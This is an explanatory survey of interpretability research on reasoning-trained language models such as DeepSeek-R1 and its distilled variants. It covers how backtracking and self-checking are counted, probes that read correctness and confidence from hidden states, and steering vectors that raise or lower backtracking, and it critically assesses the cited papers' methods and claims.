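# How reasoning-trained language models backtrack, check and correct themselves internally

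## Reasoning-trained models and the tools used to study them

A reasoning-trained language model writes out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers make such a model by further training an existing language model. The model often breaks off partway through a step, such as a line of algebra, writes "Wait" or "Hmm", and rechecks the result. It then either carries on or tries another approach. Since early 2025, researchers have tried to find out what happens inside the model at those points, what the extra training contributed, and whether the expressions of doubt in the trace reflect a real revision.

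The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, print one of its reasoning traces with a label on each sentence. The trace is for a riddle about something that has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water. It first suggests a city "without residential buildings", then adds that this "doesn't fit perfectly". The next sentence, which begins "Wait, perhaps it refers to something", suggests a thing that displays cities. The trace then applies this reading to the forests and rivers and ends with the answer, a map.

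Three behaviours overlap in those few lines. Backtracking means abandoning or reopening the current line of reasoning, as the model does in the "Wait" sentence when it drops the literal city. Verification means checking whether a step or candidate answer is right, as when the model remarks that the first candidate does not fit. Self-correction means replacing a wrong step or answer with a right one without outside help, and here it spans the whole passage, from city to map. Each behaviour can occur alone. For example, a model can check a sum, find it right and move on, or it can backtrack from a correct line of reasoning to a wrong one. Many papers use "reflection" loosely for both backtracking and verification, so their numbers are often not comparable.

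### Counting "Wait"

The easiest way to count these behaviours is to search the trace for words that suggest them. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer DeepSeek-AI had three experts list ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any prose. Responses grew much longer during the same training, which would tend to raise the count of any word.

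The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI calls this increase an "aha moment". But at step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum output length to 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and response length jumped. Longer responses may explain some of the spike, but we can't tell from a raw count of the word. DeepSeek-AI illustrates the aha moment with a trace that contains the line "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The model then returns to the original equation and squares both sides, as it did at the start of its first attempt.

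In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified a response as reflective if it contained any of five patterns. Throughout training, correct reflective responses were longer than the average response, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of extra thinking time. The method produces some of that gap, because a longer response has more chances to include a pattern such as "however".

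In most keyword counts, a single word accounts for the great majority of matches. "Wait" makes up about 97.2% of the reflection detected by the keyword list in *From Emergence to Control* (2025), and 87% of the "reversal" phrases in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026). The latter study takes unusual care over this. It froze the list before running any intervention, recomputed every rate without "wait", and used the counts only to compare conditions, because they had not yet been checked against hand labels.

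The usual alternative is to use a second language model as a judge. It receives the trace and a set of definitions, and labels each sentence or step. Venhoff and colleagues gave GPT-4o six labels, defining backtracking in one line as a decision to change approach. They acknowledge that GPT-4o produced false positives and false negatives. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) label steps by keyword and use a judge to check the labels.

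In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), labels from keywords and several judges agree on more than 85% of steps. Agreement can be this high despite many mistakes if most of the steps are plain reasoning, which is easy to agree about. In an invented example, a judge marks 200 of 1,000 steps as reflection, and the keywords catch 120 of them, miss 80 and wrongly flag 60 other steps. The two methods disagree on 140 steps and agree on 86%, even though the keywords missed 40% of the reflection steps and a third of the steps they flagged were not reflection.

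Few human labels are available to check the judges against. The largest comparison here, in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), covers 1,000 reflection steps. The judge matched a human expert on 88.7% of them, with a Cohen's κ of 0.81 (κ discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level). *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a coarser judgment, whether a trace contains any backtracking. It reports a κ of 0.712 over 60 traces, and weaker agreement between one newer judge model and two older ones. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), three annotators had the easier task of choosing whether an altered output showed more backtracking than the original, and the judges agreed with them 83% of the time. Judges are therefore fairly reliable for detecting large differences,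 but less reliable for labelling single sentences.

Even when labels agree well, the definitions still need to be settled. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* classifies "Wait" as reflection and reserves "backtracking" for phrases such as "Alternatively" and "another approach", whereas GPT-4o labelled the "Wait" sentence in the riddle above as backtracking. *Self-Verification Dilemma* separates rechecks that correct something from rechecks that only confirm, which a word search cannot do.

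*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) sets the strictest criterion for an "aha" moment. It applies the term only to a point in training where, on a given problem, earlier versions of the model failed and rarely changed course partway through, and the current version is right more often when it changes course than it is on average. A "Wait" that doesn't help the model reach a correct answer fails this test, but every keyword scheme still counts it.

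### Reward or imitation

Two kinds of training produce these traces. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own attempts and receives a reward, here mostly for a correct final answer. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 attempts at each question and scored each by rule for correctness and for format. The algorithm then compared each attempt with its group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

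where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$. Leave the format reward aside and suppose that four of the sixteen attempts are right, with reward 1, and the rest wrong, with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right attempt gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one $A = -0.58$. Training pushes up the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive $A$ and pushes down the others. Nothing in the reward refers to checking. A "Wait" inside a right attempt gains along with everything around it, whether or not it did any work.

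DeepSeek's algorithm divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this may explain part of the growth in response length that others interpret as increased reflection.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to predict token by token the reasoning traces that another model, the teacher, has written. The student learns to write "Wait" where the teacher did, without making its own attempts or receiving any reward.

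The most studied models in this field, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, learned their reasoning by distillation. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six existing Qwen and Llama models for two to three epochs (passes through the data) on 800,000 samples from the DeepSeek-R1 pipeline, without training them with RL. They are popular because they are small enough for a university laboratory and their weights are public. But these models learned to reproduce reasoning traces, and Venhoff and colleagues list transfer to RL-trained models as an open question. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025), for example, uses distilled models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters as its "aha models", although the aha moment was observed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero during RL.

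| Model | Starting point | Further training for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL only |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | supervised fine-tuning and RL in alternating stages |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (six models) | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama 3 models | distillation only |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5 base models | RL only |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | supervised fine-tuning and RL |

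Open-Reasoner-Zero is the cleanest open comparison. Hu, Zhang and colleagues applied RL directly to base models, which have only been pretrained, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. The starting point is still not quite neutral, because Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models answer questions like a chat assistant even without a prompt template. They suspect that the pretraining data included question-and-answer text.

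Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card says the model was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RL, but it doesn't give the source of the fine-tuning text. Yan and colleagues call the model "non-distilled", which may be right, but the card doesn't confirm it.

### Inside a transformer

All of these models are transformers, and most of the methods used on them rely on one feature of that design. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update in two steps:

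$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. The attention part consists of several attention heads. Each head scores how relevant every earlier position is to the current one and copies over transformed information from those positions. This is how a mistake in line three can affect what the model writes in line nine. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

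Each layer only adds to the stream, so researchers can treat the stream as a sum of contributions and look for directions in it. A direction is a vector that represents a property, such as "this step contains an error". The further an activation (the vector at a given position and layer) extends along a direction, the more of that property it supposedly has. Networks appear to store more properties than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. Single neurons therefore tend to respond to several unrelated things, so most work on backtracking studies directions instead.

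A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. The simplest kind learns a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ from labelled examples and outputs the probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the activation vector and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Researchers then score the probe on examples not used in training.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final step, which converts hidden states into word predictions, directly to the residual stream at a middle layer. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) applies the lens to DeepSeek-R1-style models. Words that signal a turn or a summary become prominent in intermediate layers, while others, such as those that open a reflection, become likely only in later layers. The lens can show only what the vocabulary can express, so a layer whose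 output looks like gibberish may still hold information the model uses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions whose meanings aren't specified in advance. It learns a large dictionary of vectors $f_1, f_2, \dots$, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum, $x \approx \sum_j a_j f_j$, with nearly all of the coefficients $a_j$ equal to zero. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the text on which it is active, which is an error-prone step. A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models at once.

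### Finding a direction and pushing on it

The commonest way to get a direction for backtracking is a subtraction. Collect activations from a set $D_+$ of places where the model backtracks and a set $D_-$ where it does not, average each set, and take the difference:

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p).$$

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but this invented example uses two to keep the calculation short. If the three backtracking activations are $(3,1)$, $(5,1)$ and $(4,4)$, their mean is $(4,2)$. If the three others are $(1,2)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, their mean is $(1,1)$. The difference between the means is then $u = (4,2) - (1,1) = (3,1)$.

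Venhoff and colleagues instead use the whole dataset as $D_-$. In the invented example, the overall mean is $(2.5, 1.5)$, so the difference becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, which points the same way but is half as long. The length matters little because they rescale their vectors afterwards.

Steering means adding a multiple of $u$ to the activation while the model is writing:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda u.$$

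With $\lambda = 0.5$, a new activation $x = (2,1)$ becomes $(3.5, 1.5)$, which is closer to the backtracking examples. With $\lambda = -0.5$, it becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the direction controls backtracking, the model should write "Wait" more often when $\lambda = 0.5$ and less often when $\lambda = -0.5$.

Ablation means removing something, such as an attention head or the part of $x$ that lies along $u$, and checking what stops working. Here, subtracting the part along $u$, $0.7u = (2.1, 0.7)$, from $x$ leaves $(-0.1, 0.3)$, which is perpendicular to $u$ and so has no part along it.

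Any faults in the labels carry over into the subtraction. If keywords chose $D_+$ and nearly all the matches were "wait", then $u$ may partly represent the word and only partly represent reconsidering. Yan and colleagues face this problem because they select steps by keyword and take the activation at the first token of each step, which in a reflective step will often be "Wait". Venhoff and colleagues reduce the problem, but don't remove it, by also including the token just before the labelled passage and avoiding early layers, where the vectors mostly encode which word is present.

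### Four questions

Claims about a "backtracking mechanism" tend to run together four questions that need different evidence.

A probe that predicts errors on unseen traces, or a consistent reading from the logit lens, is evidence that the model represents the property being studied, but not that later parts of the model use it. A probe can instead detect a correlate of that property, such as the difficulty of the problem.

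Only an intervention can settle whether the representation causes the behaviour. Steering and ablation test slightly different claims. If adding $u$ produces more backtracking, the direction can drive the behaviour. Ablation tests whether the model normally depends on $u$, which it does if backtracking disappears when $u$ is removed. Adding a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model's output, so a steering result is more informative when compared with the effect of a random vector of the same length.

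To tell whether training created a self-correction behavior, researchers have to make the same measurement in the model from which training started. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not undergone RL, and found that its answers already included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A rise in the behavior's frequency during RL is therefore weak evidence that RL created anything new. A related model is not a substitute for the actual starting model. Venhoff and colleagues found more backtracking in five distilled models than in five baselines, but for at least three of the pairs the baseline was an instruction-tuned sibling of the model that DeepSeek-AI had fine-tuned.

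A simple correlation can mislead about whether reflection improves a model's answers. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Yan and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the share of reflective steps rose, on both grade-school and competition mathematics. They do not conclude that reflection does harm, since hard questions lead to both more reflection and more mistakes. Separating the effect of reflection from the difficulty of the question requires varying the amount of reflection on the same question. Even then, the comparison covers only the benefit while the model is answering, not any benefit from training. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which reflection rarely changed the final output, yet training on traces that contained it made the model's first attempts more accurate.

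## Probes that read correctness and confidence from hidden states

Reasoning-trained models often reach a right answer and then keep checking it. They may do this because they have no internal signal at that point of whether an intermediate answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for such a signal in five of the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and in QwQ-32B, whose training included RL.

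### Scoring intermediate answers

The researchers split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted each chunk's answer and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe received the last-layer activation at the last token of each chunk and estimated the probability that the chunk's answer was right. The probe could have one small hidden layer, but the selection procedure yielded a linear probe for 15 of the 24 pairings of model and dataset.

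Two scores matter here. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether the probabilities mean what they claim. It sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of right answers,

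$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_b - \text{mean prediction}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$. The table gives the AUC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the ECE in brackets. GSM8K contains grade-school mathematics, MATH and AIME contain competition problems (AIME's are harder), and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
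|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH transfer well to the other. On AIME they still rank answers fairly well, but their probabilities are far off. The mix of right and wrong answers probably explains part of this, since 77% of this model's training chunks on MATH contained a right answer, compared with 35% on AIME. The probes transfer poorly from mathematics to logic.

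The paper's summary slightly overstates its results. It reports that every within-dataset AUC is above 0.7 and every ECE is below 0.1, but the KnowLogic AUC cited earlier is 0.67, and the ECE reaches 0.14 for one model on AIME. The result for QwQ-32B on GSM8K is weaker than its 83% accuracy suggests, because the probe labelled almost every answer "right" (its recall was 0.99) and always guessing "right" would have been about as accurate.

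The same method worked much less well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning traces strengthened the signal. The comparison is imperfect because the instruct and distilled models were trained separately from the same base model. The instruct model also wrote only one short solution per problem, so its probe had at most 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 chunks for the distilled model.

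Hidden states carry some information about whether an answer will be right before the answer appears. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, probes at the end of each paragraph inside a chunk predicted whether the coming answer would be right. Their accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% halfway through and 74% at the 95% mark, with a peak of 79%. The early 65% is unimpressive because most answers in the dataset are right, but the AUC, which gives no credit for constant guessing, also rose as the answer approached.

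Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the same model early, cutting each trace at the first intermediate answer that scored above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, against 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19% without lowering accuracy. At similar token use, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, against 87.4% for the probe.

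### Problem difficulty as a rival explanation

A probe can score well on correctness without any information about the particular answer. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of answers to easy and hard questions, with 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones answered correctly. A probe that detects only whether the question is easy will label 75% of the right answers and 12.5% of the wrong ones as correct. Its AUC is then $(0.75 + 0.875)/2 \approx 0.81$, about what the Llama-8B probes achieve on mathematics.

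*Understanding Aha Moments* tested whether these models encode difficulty, using two kinds of puzzle whose difficulty the researchers could set: working out who is lying on an island of truth-tellers and liars, and combining given numbers to reach a target. For each layer, the researchers projected the last token's activation onto the main axes of variation in the data and measured how well the difficulty levels formed separate clusters along the second axis. The paper reports that the levels separate more clearly with depth in two Qwen2.5-Math instruct models, but less clearly with depth in the R1-Distill models of the same sizes. It concludes that the distilled models come to treat easy problems as harder and hard ones as easier, and offers this as an explanation for overthinking.

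The numbers don't support so much. The clustering measure, the silhouette score, compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and runs from −1 to 1, with values near 0 for clusters that overlap. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, the instruct model's score rises from −0.010 to 0.010, while the distilled model's falls from 0.007 to −0.045. All of these values mean that the difficulty levels overlap almost completely along that axis. The difference in trend may be real, but "well-defined" clusters in the early layers of the distilled models are not visible in the scores. The study also didn't change any activation to see whether the model's behaviour followed.

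The same paper also compares the probability that a sentence will open with a conversational word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" with the probability that it will open with a plain reasoning word such as "Calculate". In the distilled models, the conversational words become more likely relative to the plain reasoning words as the puzzles get harder. Difficulty therefore affects both the words at which Zhang and colleagues divide the text into chunks and the chance that an answer is right.

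### Decoding the final answer early

A different kind of probe predicts which answer the model will eventually give, whether or not it is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on DeepSeek-R1-0528 (an updated R1) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, both trained with RL. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

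Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each earlier token and pools the activations accordingly, did better. The researchers compared it with two other methods at the same points in the trace. One cut the trace short and made the model answer at once. The other used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge from the text so far whether the trace had committed to an answer.

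On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the text showed a commitment to an answer. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90% before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On GPQA, the probe, the forced answers and the text reader all started near chance and mostly improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader gained accuracy along the trace. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

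They also tested whether backtracking occurs in traces where the probe is already certain. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. A language model labelled backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in 2.0% of the steps in those traces, and in 4.5% of the steps in the others. This roughly twofold difference is much weaker than the abstract's claim that such behaviours occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's belief shifts a lot. Question difficulty could also explain the difference, because easy questions would produce both a confident probe and few second thoughts, and the comparison adjusts only for the number of steps.

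The timing within a trace is even less clear. If changes in R1's internal beliefs caused its written reconsiderations, shifts in the probe's output should come first. This held on MMLU, where reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift as in other windows. The pattern did not appear on GPQA, reversed in GPT-OSS, and changed substantially with the window size and threshold.

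For R1 on MMLU, stopping at 95% probe confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, without thresholds.) *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) extends this stopping rule by training an attention probe to predict whether forcing an answer at each step would give no guess, a provisional guess or the final answer. The model stops after several "final" predictions in a row. This rule beat cutting traces at a fixed percentage at every setting tested.

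These results assume that the probe detects an answer the model has settled on, but it might instead detect the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished these possibilities using a synthetic task with several named candidates. At the token just before the model first wrote a wrong candidate's name, they trained the same kind of probe to predict either that name or the eventual answer. In Qwen3.5-4B with thinking mode off, the probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time but the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote its final answer, and was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

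The ordering reversed in Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on, when a probe pooled the whole trace so far on MMLU questions: the eventual answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The setting resembles Boppana and colleagues', and the result supports their reading of MMLU. But the model, task, positions and probe all changed at once, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues' probe is more exposed to this problem. Many of their chunks end just before a paragraph containing "wait" or "alternatively", and the last-layer activation at that point feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. The probe could therefore learn that a model is usually right when it is about to finish and less often right when it is about to write "Wait". That would still be information about correctness, but because it would come from the decision to continue, it could not explain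 that decision.

### Stated confidence and noticed errors

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a simpler case, in which a model answers a factual question and then rates its own confidence. To test whether the model computes the rating only when asked or prepares it earlier, they changed activations at the line break right after the answer. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so activations there cannot reflect a later request for a rating. In Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model, steering at that line break raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated. Swapping in the activation from a low-confidence question also lowered it.

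In a version with a short prompt, the researchers also blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the position that produces the rating to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking that position's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model apparently assesses the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieves the assessment later. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for measures based on the answer's token probabilities. Most of these experiments suppressed written reasoning, but patching and swapping gave similar results in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

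The stored assessment also predicts whether a model will notice a mistake. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether they were right. It accepted 98% of the right answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones. A probe at the line break predicted which of the wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUC 0.96) better than the best combination of stated confidence and other outward signals did (AUC 0.72). Both were much worse at predicting whether a second attempt would succeed, with AUCs of 0.61 for the probe and 0.48 for the outward signals.

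Activation patching connected this signal to behaviour. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, Gemma almost lost its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original activation only at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only the line-break activation did not reduce it, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. The researchers suggest that reasoning-trained models learned to act on this signal when they backtrack, but they didn't test that idea. Neither model in the study was trained to reason at length, and the tasks involved no reasoning trace.

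A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to the signals in its hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes on instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that reached 0.6 to 0.8 on an AUC-type score for questions where stated confidence was near chance. Anthropic's 2025 work on introspection gives evidence of another kind of internal check, on whether an output was intended rather than whether it is correct. The Decoder's *language models can perceive some of their own internal states* describes an experiment in which researchers forced a model to output "bread" in place of another answer. The model usually apologised when asked whether it had meant to say it. When the researchers had first injected the concept of bread into its activations, the model said the word was intentional.

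### Controls for each misreading

The table matches the ways a probe result can mislead with the experiments that would expose them.

| Possible misreading | Control | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present but unused | Change the activation and watch the behaviour | Kumaran and colleagues, in both studies; Han and colleagues tried, but their intervention failed its own checks |
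| The probe reads surface cues in the text | Train an equally strong classifier on the text alone | None; Boppana and colleagues' text reader comes closest |
| The probe reads problem difficulty | Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, or adjust for a difficulty estimate | Kumaran and colleagues, in the error study, by adjustment |
| The probe reads the next words | Train a second probe on those words at the same position | Han and colleagues |
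| The probe is flexible enough to fit noise | Shuffle the training labels | Han and colleagues |

The risk in the first row occurs in practice. In Gemma, confidence can also be read from the token after the line break, but steering or patching there changed nothing. Probing alone would not have clearly distinguished that token from the line break itself.

Boppana and colleagues' text reader only partly controls for surface cues. They told it not to guess unless the trace had indicated an answer, whereas the probe learned from thousands of examples to guess from anything available. A classifier trained on the trace's text could also pick up cues such as the length of the trace so far.

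The error study adjusted for difficulty using a separate estimate of how reliably Gemma could retrieve the answer to each question. After this adjustment, the line-break signal still helped predict which answers Gemma would change and which changes would succeed. Zhang and colleagues did not adjust for difficulty, although their data would allow a stricter test because one trace can contain both right and wrong answers to the same question.

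None of these controls explains why a model keeps checking when it has a strong signal of correctness. Zhang and colleagues infer from their early-stopping results that models fail to use the signal. But a probe score of 0.85 still leaves about a 15% chance of error, and a reward for correct final answers does not penalize extra tokens. A model could use the signal fully and still continue until it was nearly certain. Distinguishing the two cases would require raising or lowering the signal partway through a trace and seeing whether the model stops sooner or later. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Boppana and colleagues did this.

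## Steering backtracking up and down

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether steering could control how often distilled models backtrack. They also built steering vectors for expressing uncertainty, testing examples and recalling facts.

### One vector for each behaviour

Venhoff and colleagues chose these behaviours after reading 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. They compared five distilled models with five baselines on 100 tasks. Backtracking made up 4% of the distilled models' sentences and 1% of the baselines'. Uncertainty made up 9% and 2%, while testing examples made up almost equal shares, at 6% and 5%. The distilled models also wrote nearly twice as many sentences, so they backtracked about once per response, compared with once in every seven responses for the baselines.

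In a workshop abstract, Venhoff and colleagues describe a steering experiment with 300 tasks and two distilled models. The fuller paper uses 500 tasks and three distilled models (R1-Distill-Llama-8B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 500 tasks in ten categories, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. Each model could write at most 1,000 tokens per task, so the experiment covers only the opening of any long trace.

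The researchers computed each vector as a difference between mean activations. From each passage that GPT-4o had given the relevant label, they used up to ten tokens, plus the token just before the passage. The model predicts the passage's first word at that earlier token, so the average includes the point where the behaviour begins. The researchers then rescaled each vector to the length of the mean activation.

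This gives a separate vector for every layer, and the researchers needed to choose one. They scored each layer by how much its vector would change the model's next-token predictions if they added it just before a labelled passage. Running the model again for every layer and passage would be slow, so they used an approximation called attribution patching,

$$\Delta L \approx u^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a},$$

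where $u$ is the vector, $a$ is the activation and $L$ measures the change in the output. The scores peaked in the middle layers. Llama-8B also had high scores in its first layers, which the researchers excluded as too closely tied to particular words. They chose layer 12 for backtracking in Llama-8B, layer 17 in Qwen-1.5B and layer 29 in Qwen-14B. For uncertainty the layers were 12, 18 and 29, and for testing examples 12, 15 and 29. The score doesn't distinguish a change towards backtracking from any other change, so a layer where the vector merely scrambled the output could also score well.

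On 50 new tasks, adding the vector for a behaviour made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common or removed it. Venhoff and colleagues report the sizes of these effects only in a bar chart, without exact numbers. Backtracking made up around 4% of sentences before steering, so subtraction could lower it by only about four percentage points, or one sentence per response. GPT-4o supplied the labels used both to build the vectors and to judge the steered traces. If it wrongly labelled some uses of "Wait" as backtracking, a vector that produced more of those uses would appear to work.

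Most of the vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but those for backtracking and uncertainty overlapped moderately. Venhoff and colleagues consider these two separate mechanisms and suggest that models often express uncertainty before they change approach.

### Repeating an answer already found

A model might backtrack because it has low confidence in its current answer. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three 32-billion-parameter models. Two of them, Olmo 3 32B Think from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen 3 32B, had undergone RL. The third was R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

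The study focuses on answer proposals, sentences that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. The researchers collected up to four traces for each of up to 200 questions from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. They kept only traces that reached a final answer, and used a language model to find the proposals. They treated words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" as backtracking words.

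| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those traces | Mid-trace proposals with a backtracking word next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84% | 8.6 | 61% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89% | 6.0 | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 88% | 4.7 | 62% |

The models therefore usually repeated an answer they already had. After the last proposal in a trace, a backtracking word came next less than 2% of the time.

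These counts don't show that the repeated checks were useless. A model can fix a mistake in its working before it first proposes an answer, and the counts don't include such corrections. The single answer can also be wrong, and then more doubt might have helped. The judge missed about a fifth of the proposals in a hand-labelled sample of mathematics traces, so the counts could leave out further repeats and some changes of answer.

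### A direction taken from stated confidence

To measure confidence, Cheng and colleagues paused the model after a proposal and added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. For example, a model that gave 6 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each would have a stated confidence of 7.

Stated confidence poorly predicted whether the model would stop. Its rank correlation with commitment (whether a proposal was the last one in its trace) was 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within single traces. Because most proposals are not final, even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.59 and 0.57, respectively. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlation across proposals was 0.01.

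The researchers nevertheless used these ratings to find a direction. They took 100 proposals with confidence above the median and 100 below it, and subtracted the second group's average activation from the first's. They measured the activations at the last token of the confidence prompt, just before the model gave its rating. The directions from the five benchmarks were similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

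For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at mid-trace proposals from the average at final ones. They tested both directions on 500 proposals, about half of them final, by steering a single token. The table shows the effects of subtracting and then adding the best version of each direction.

| Model | Direction | Change in probability of a backtracking word | Change in stated confidence (0–9) |
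|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
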